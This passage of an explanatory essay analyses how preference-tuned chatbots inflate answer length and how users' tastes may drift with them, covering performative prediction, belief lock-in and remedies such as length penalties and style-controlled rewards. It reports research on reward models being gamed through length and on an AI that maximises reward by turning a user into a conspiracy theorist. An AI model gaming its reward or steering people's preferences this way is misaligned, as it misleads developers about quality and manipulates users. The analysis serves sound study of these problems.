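As an invented example, suppose σ is 50 words, r is 0.0012 and β is 0.1. When two answers differ in length by 100 words, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the longer one only 53% of the time, yet the average answer grows by 30 words. Halving the penalty β would make it grow by 60. Real readers eventually stop wanting more words, but this reward model's score keeps rising with length, so a chatbot that starts at the ideal length ends up beyond it.

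Singhal and colleagues observed this kind of growth in 2023. When they tuned a model on the WebGPT comparisons, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, although contractors had only slightly favoured longer answers. To find out why its scores had risen, they grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. Only 2% of the gain came from higher scores among answers of similar length.

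Growth in length alone doesn't prove overshoot, because the original 100-token answers may have been too short. But when Singhal and colleagues rescaled the scores during training, answers averaged 128 tokens, and language models standing in for human raters chose them over the 230-token answers 49% of the time. The roughly 100 extra tokens had gained almost nothing. The models may have favoured length themselves, in which case people would have valued the extra tokens even less.

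Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. The model trained this way beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained on the full reward model. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, so the gain didn't come just from writing as much as possible. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model kept the answers sensible as they grew. Tripling that penalty in the ordinary training reduced the growth in answer length from 130 tokens to 20. The bell-curve formula predicts growth of about 43 tokens, so it is only a rough guide.

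Later developers have not eliminated the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way models raise their scores without becoming more useful. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a discount for long answers. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained without the discount produced solutions of 5,788 tokens with 87.2% accuracy, while the model trained with it used 2,405 tokens and reached 88.7%. Much of that text is the model's working rather than the answer users read. But when Li and colleagues tuned a chat model, the discount again saved many tokens without lowering the reward.

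The models tuned on PRISM's ratings also wrote longer answers than the ordinary model, even though the rated answers were short. The tuning may have overshot the length participants wanted, or it may have brought the answers closer to that length.

A trained model can also write shorter answers than its users prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, and four of them chose the correct solution more often when it was concise than when it was verbose. One model's accuracy was 81.2% when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. If a chatbot trained with such a reward model wrote 30 words fewer than its users preferred, and users learned at the same rate as before, T would fall by 15 words a round. A growing preference for short answers could therefore be an acquired taste rather than wear-out.

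Retraining without preference data seems less likely to start a loop. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a test in which repeated fine-tuning rarely strengthened a model's traits. The paper describes preference tuning as a more plausible way for traits to strengthen, because users may favour a trait and then drift further towards it. But users may also stop liking the trait when it becomes extreme, the paper adds. In the illustration, a limit on the length users tolerate would stop the loop even without any pull back.

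### When retraining settles down

The loop is an example of a more general problem, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey this field and give two examples. A website that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. An acquired taste resembles the video example, because the chatbot's style creates demand for more of it, while wear-out resembles the road example.

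In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining settles in such cases. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that appear after its release. Retraining on those data produces the same model.

Their theorem depends on three quantities. The first, ε, measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The second, β, measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction of training. (This is a different β from the penalty above.) The third, γ, measures how sharply the training loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

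ε × β / γ < 1

and the distance to that point shrinks by at least this factor each round.

To apply this to answer length, suppose the training loss is the squared distance between the chatbot's length and its target of T + b. Then β / γ is 1, and the condition is that one extra word from the chatbot must raise users' preferred length by less than one word. The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the latest model, so each round must last long enough for users to adapt fully to one chatbot. Setting the change in T to zero gives the preference they reach:

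T = (a × S + m × T₀) / (a + m)

With a = 0.5 and m = 0.25, each extra word in S adds two-thirds of a word to T, so the condition holds. The chatbots' answers grow to 330 words, then 350, then 363, and level off at 390, the same length as in the earlier calculation. Without the pull back, each extra word in S adds a full word to T, so the condition fails and answers grow by 30 words every round.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a mathematical result about retraining, but did not measure how quickly people's tastes change. The theorem also doesn't cover real chatbots, because it requires a training loss that has a single lowest point and rises steeply on every side, which large neural networks don't have. The theorem does show that a feedback loop need not grow without limit, and that the outcome depends on how strongly people respond.

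*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) is closer to the chatbot case. In its framework, a model's outputs change users' preferences, those preferences determine which outputs users keep, and the kept outputs train the next model. Earlier theories of models trained on their own selected outputs treated users' preferences as fixed.

### Which of a user's tastes should count

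After ten rounds in the first case, users prefer 450 words and the chatbot writes 480. The answers are 30 words too long by users' current taste and 180 words too long by their original taste. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the choice between such standards can decide which behaviour counts as best.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" extends the usual mathematics of sequential decisions so that a person's way of scoring outcomes can change, partly because of what the AI does. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, it gets a higher total by converting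 him when there are three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who have two possible ways of scoring outcomes and can change permanently from one to the other. If the average score after the change can be higher than any achievable without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The theorem describes optimal behavior under a given objective, so it doesn't show that existing chatbots do this.

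The length loop needs no such planning, because each chatbot in the illustration only fits the latest ratings and the change in taste is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues also warn that collecting fresh ratings may not correct a taste that an AI has influenced, because people may sincerely ask for more of what they now like. This warning applies directly to the length loop, where new ratings after ten rounds would show that users want about 450 words.

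The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them. An AI that serves people's initial preferences can hold them to tastes they have good reason to abandon. For example, someone who wanted 300 words in 2023 may now use chatbots for work that needs 450. A more cautious objective allows a change only if it would be at least as good as doing nothing under every taste the person might have. If doing nothing means leaving answers at 330 words, longer answers would be worse for someone who prefers 300 and shorter ones would be worse for someone who prefers 450, so the chatbot could never change the length.

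### Lock-in of beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loop in beliefs. In its mathematical model, many people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from what the people believe and reports a combined estimate, which they treat as independent evidence. Because that estimate already includes their beliefs, they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and they count the same evidence again in the next round.

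Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's beliefs, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group almost never converges on the truth, however much evidence it collects. Below that threshold it does. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cross it. The loop in beliefs thus depends on influence in both directions, as the length loop depends on both learning and retraining. Answer length has no true value to get wrong, however, and the theorem concerns people who grow more confident each time they repeat a belief, which users need not do about length.

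Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 people, gave them opinions on four contested topics, and had them repeatedly consult an AI that summarised their views. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the mechanism can operate in simulated people, who may be easier to persuade than real people.

Qiu and colleagues took their real-world evidence from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT. By their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

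The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and it is mixed. Over the whole year, the variety of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed frequent users individually, variety fell after updates in all six of their tests, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They don't know why the drops happened. A new version might attract different tasks, for example. None of these results concerns style, so they don't show that the same people came to prefer longer answers.

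### Ways to damp the loop

A developer can weaken the loop by reducing the overshoot, by making the chatbot depend less on recent ratings, or by letting users choose a length. The table shows how the effects of these measures differ in the illustration when a = 0.5, there is no pull back and the original preference is 300 words.

| Change to training | What users come to prefer | What the chatbot writes |
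|---|---|---|
| None | 15 words more each round | 15 words more each round |
| A penalty cuts overshoot from 30 words to 10 | 5 words more each round | 5 words more each round |
| Length no longer affects the reward, and the chatbot stays at 330 words | 330 | 330 |
| Original ratings count for 20% | 450 | 450 |
| Original ratings count for 50% | 360 | 360 |

A length penalty, which subtracts points for each extra word, slows the loop but doesn't stop it unless it removes the overshoot completely. It can also make answers worse. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, training failed in two of their three settings. In the third, answers fell from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters chose them over the unpenalised answers only 44% of the time.

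Li and colleagues explain one reason. If the penalty is a subtraction, a model can raise its total by writing a very short answer, even a bad one. They instead divide the reward by

1 + α × (answer length / average length)

where α sets the strength of the discount. Suppose a good answer of average length earns 0.9 and a bad one half as long earns 0.1. Subtracting 2 points per average length gives −1.1 for the good answer and −0.9 for the bad one, so the bad answer wins. Dividing with α = 2 gives 0.3 and 0.05, so the good answer wins.

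A length penalty can also move the problem to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. If users can acquire a taste for confident answers, the company would have replaced a feedback loop that lengthens answers with one that makes them more overconfident.

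A style-controlled reward applies the idea behind Arena's style control to training, by removing the part of an answer's score that its length or formatting predicts. If this works, changes in users' taste for length no longer affect the chatbot. Users still get used to its 330-word answers, but that doesn't make the next chatbot's answers longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind, by Huang and colleagues, raised the average score of 33 reward models on a standard test by 3.11 points.

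The benefit of removing length's influence depends on what else the reward model has learned. *One Bias After Another* removed it from five models. For the model whose accuracy had dropped to 56.2% on verbose correct solutions, accuracy rose to 75.5% on those solutions and barely changed on concise ones. An older model that favoured length had learned little else to judge by, and its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% on the verbose solutions and stayed below 50% on the concise ones.

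Keeping older ratings in the training data anchors the chatbot to earlier tastes. If they count for a fifth of the target length, the loop levels off at 450 words instead of rising forever. It does so slowly, and T is still about 398 after ten rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a public chatbot, suggests that old and new ratings can be used together, because its reward models predicted choices in older batches about as well, or slightly better, after training on newer ones. When the two sets of ratings conflict about length, the company still has to decide how much weight to give each. If people's needs have really changed, the old ratings keep the chatbot from adapting, which is Carroll and colleagues' objection to serving initial preferences.

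Users can escape the loop by specifying a length, because someone who asks for 300 words and gets them has no overshoot to adapt to. A setting that only adjusts the default is weaker, because answers still lengthen as the default grows. If it shortens answers by a fifth, it gives 264 words when the default is 330 and 384 when the default has grown to 480. Automatic personalisation is weaker still, because a chatbot that infers each person's taste from their ratings can overshoot for each of them separately. Qiu and colleagues argue similarly that personalisation turns one large echo chamber of beliefs into many small ones.

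A developer also needs to check that the remedy worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of existing answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or reduces quality, even if the evaluator knows every answer's true quality. An evaluator can tell these outcomes apart by checking the newly trained chatbot's own answers for several biases at once. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to show which outcome had occurred.

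### Why rising approval is ambiguous

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a model can come to fit its data better either by learning what people already want or by steering them towards wanting what it provides. In the illustration, the first chatbot writes 330 words for people who prefer 300, which is 30 too many. After a round of use they prefer 315, so the same chatbot is only 15 words over and approval rises, even though the chatbot has not improved.

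The next release is again 30 words too long, so approval measured this way goes up and down without a lasting rise. A developer who compares each release with the first chatbot would see a lasting rise. After ten rounds, the newest chatbot is 30 words from what users prefer, while the first is 120 words away. If each hundred words of distance lowers an answer's score by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the newest wins with probability sigmoid(0.45), or 61%, even when the content is equally good. The newest would also have won 61% of the time if tastes had stayed the same and the content had improved by 0.45, so the developer can't tell from the win rate whether tastes changed or the content improved.

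Comparing the newest chatbot with the previous version partly reveals the problem. The previous version's answers are 465 words long, only 15 too many, so the newest wins 48% of the time if the content is equal. But a small improvement in content, which most releases probably bring, would hide that two-point disadvantage.

If the pull back stops answer length from changing between releases, the warning disappears. Users who prefer 360 words get 390, and a model retrained on their ratings writes 390 again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a model produces give no reason to change it. Those data would not show the developer that people had once preferred 300 words.

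To separate better content from a changed taste, the developer needs judgements from people whose taste has not changed in the same way. It could keep a random group of users on the first chatbot and have them compare answers from the first and newest versions without knowing which is which. If tastes had changed but content had not, this group would still prefer about 315 to 330 words, because it would have adapted only to the first chatbot. If the group preferred 330 words, the newest version's answers would be 150 words away from that length, and the group would choose that version only 32% of the time. If the content had improved by 0.45 and the newest version also wrote 330 words, the group would choose it 61% of the time, like everyone else.

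A cheaper test is to have raters judge the same pairs of answers every few months. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch changes in how annotators label. If raters shift towards the longer answers, better chatbots can't be the cause, because the answers haven't changed. To link the shift to exposure to long answers, the developer would still need pairs with known errors and some raters who had read fewer long answers.
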